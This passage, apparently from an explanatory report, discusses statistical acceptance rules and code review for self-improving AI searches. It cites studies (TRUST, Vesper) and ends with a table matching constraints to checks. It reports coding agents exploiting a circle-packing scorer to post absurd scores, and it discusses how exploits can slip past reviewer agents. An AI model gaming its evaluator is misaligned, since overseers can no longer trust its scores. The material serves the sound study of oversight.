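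Wu and colleagues handle an unlimited number of candidates by giving each test a share of a fixed error budget. With a budget of 5%, one of their schedules gives test number k a share of

5% / (k × (k + 1)),

which is 2.5% for the first test, about 0.8% for the second and about 0.4% for the third. The shares never add up to more than 5%, so the probability of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement stays below 5%. In the treasurer's test, the first candidate would need 368 clean runs and the twentieth would need 900. The evaluator, the test data and the record of how much budget remains all have to stay outside the part that the search can modify.

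They simulated 2,000 searches without such a rule, each lasting 40 rounds. Each search accepted any candidate with a better score on eight tasks, and 76.5% of the searches adopted at least one change that was no improvement.

The strict rule needs much more evidence. Wu and colleagues give a formula for one simple test, which requires about 2,000 tasks for an 80% chance of accepting a 10-point improvement at the 2.5% level, and about 51,000 for a 2-point improvement. Better tests need fewer tasks, but a designer who has only a few hundred will still reject many small improvements.

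Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, settle for a weaker guarantee so that they can keep more changes. Their method, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted changes that are unacceptably worse than the version they replace, instead of the chance of accepting even one. They tested it on agents that edited their own harnesses for answering questions and writing programs. When the agents kept any version with a higher validation score, an average of 46% of the accepted changes were no better than what they replaced. With TRUST, the figure was 2.8%, and the final scores were higher on average than with any other rule they tried.

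Gao and colleagues attribute these mistakes to chance and to repeated use of the same validation tasks, but the comparison doesn't separate the two causes. TRUST corrects for reuse by requiring stronger evidence when it reuses a task from an earlier round. The designer chooses the size of this correction, and the guarantee holds only if the correction is at least as large as the real effect of reuse, which nobody knows in advance.

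The guarantee a designer needs depends on how much harm a bad change could do. She can accept an occasional mistake among many improvements if a bad change only lowers the score a little. But if one bad change could empty the firm's account, she should limit the chance of accepting even one.

### Reviewing the change

A reviewer reads the new code and judges whether it does what the designer wants. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, built this step into a search called Vesper. The task was to fit 26 non-overlapping circles in a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. After each candidate received its score, a second agent inspected its code and removed the candidate from the search if it exploited the scoring program instead of solving the problem.

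The reviewer flagged 7.8% of the candidates written by GPT-5.2-Codex in one set of runs and 16.6% in another, where the agents could also consult a record of earlier attempts. It flagged none of the candidates written by the weaker GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Without review, GPT-5.2-Codex's highest recorded score was above 10 billion, while the best legitimate solutions score about 2.636.

A simple upper bound is enough to reject a score of 10 billion without a reviewer. The areas of the 26 circles can't add up to more than 1, and for a given total area the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are the same size, so the sum can't exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88. Ishibashi and colleagues used a similar rule for the runs without review, discarding every score above 3 afterward. A reviewer is more useful against a program that lets the circles overlap slightly and reports a believable 2.65,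 although a better scoring program would catch that too.

Review didn't clearly improve the search. With the stronger model and no record of earlier attempts, the best valid score was 2.63599 with or without review. With the weaker model, scores were lower with review, perhaps because it used up part of the budget. There were only two runs of each kind, so small differences are weak evidence.

Ishibashi and colleagues don't report how many exploits the reviewer missed or how many honest programs it flagged. Even a good reviewer can miss several exploits when a search produces many. In the runs with the record of earlier attempts, the reviewer flagged an average of 92 candidates. If it caught 95% of the exploits and flagged no honest programs, about five exploits got through, and any of them could spread to later versions.

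A designer can estimate how often a reviewer misses exploits by planting known ones among the changes it reads. If it catches 299 in a row, it probably misses fewer than 1% of exploits drawn from the same collection. But a search keeps whatever gets past the reviewer, so the exploits that get through will tend to be the kinds the reviewer is worst at recognizing. The same applies to a human reviewer, who also gets tired and can read far fewer changes in a night than a search can produce.

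### Matching the rule to the constraint

A designer can use different acceptance rules for different constraints. The treasurer can choose a rule for each constraint and install a new version only if it passes them all.

| Constraint | Example | Acceptance rule | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the code contains | It calls only approved functions | Automatic check of the code | Approved functions combine into a forbidden effect |
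| The same answers at lower cost | A faster routine for adding up invoices | Proof of equality, plus speed measurements | The original is wrong, or the timing reveals a secret |
| A definite event never happens | No supplier receives more than $1,000 in a day without approval | Proof attached to each version, or a run-time monitor | The formal model or the monitor omits a way to pay |
| Failures are rare | The program misreads fewer than 1% of invoices | Held-out test with a fixed number of clean runs | Real invoices differ from the test, or the search learns the test |
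| The new version is better | It settles more invoices correctly | Comparison on held-out tasks, with an error budget | The score leaves out something that matters |
| Nobody can state the rule exactly | Messages to suppliers aren't misleading | Review, with planted violations to measure the reviewer | The search finds what the reviewer overlooks |
| The acceptance rule stays sound | A new version of the proof checker | Decision by people outside the system | They approve a flaw that affects every later decision |
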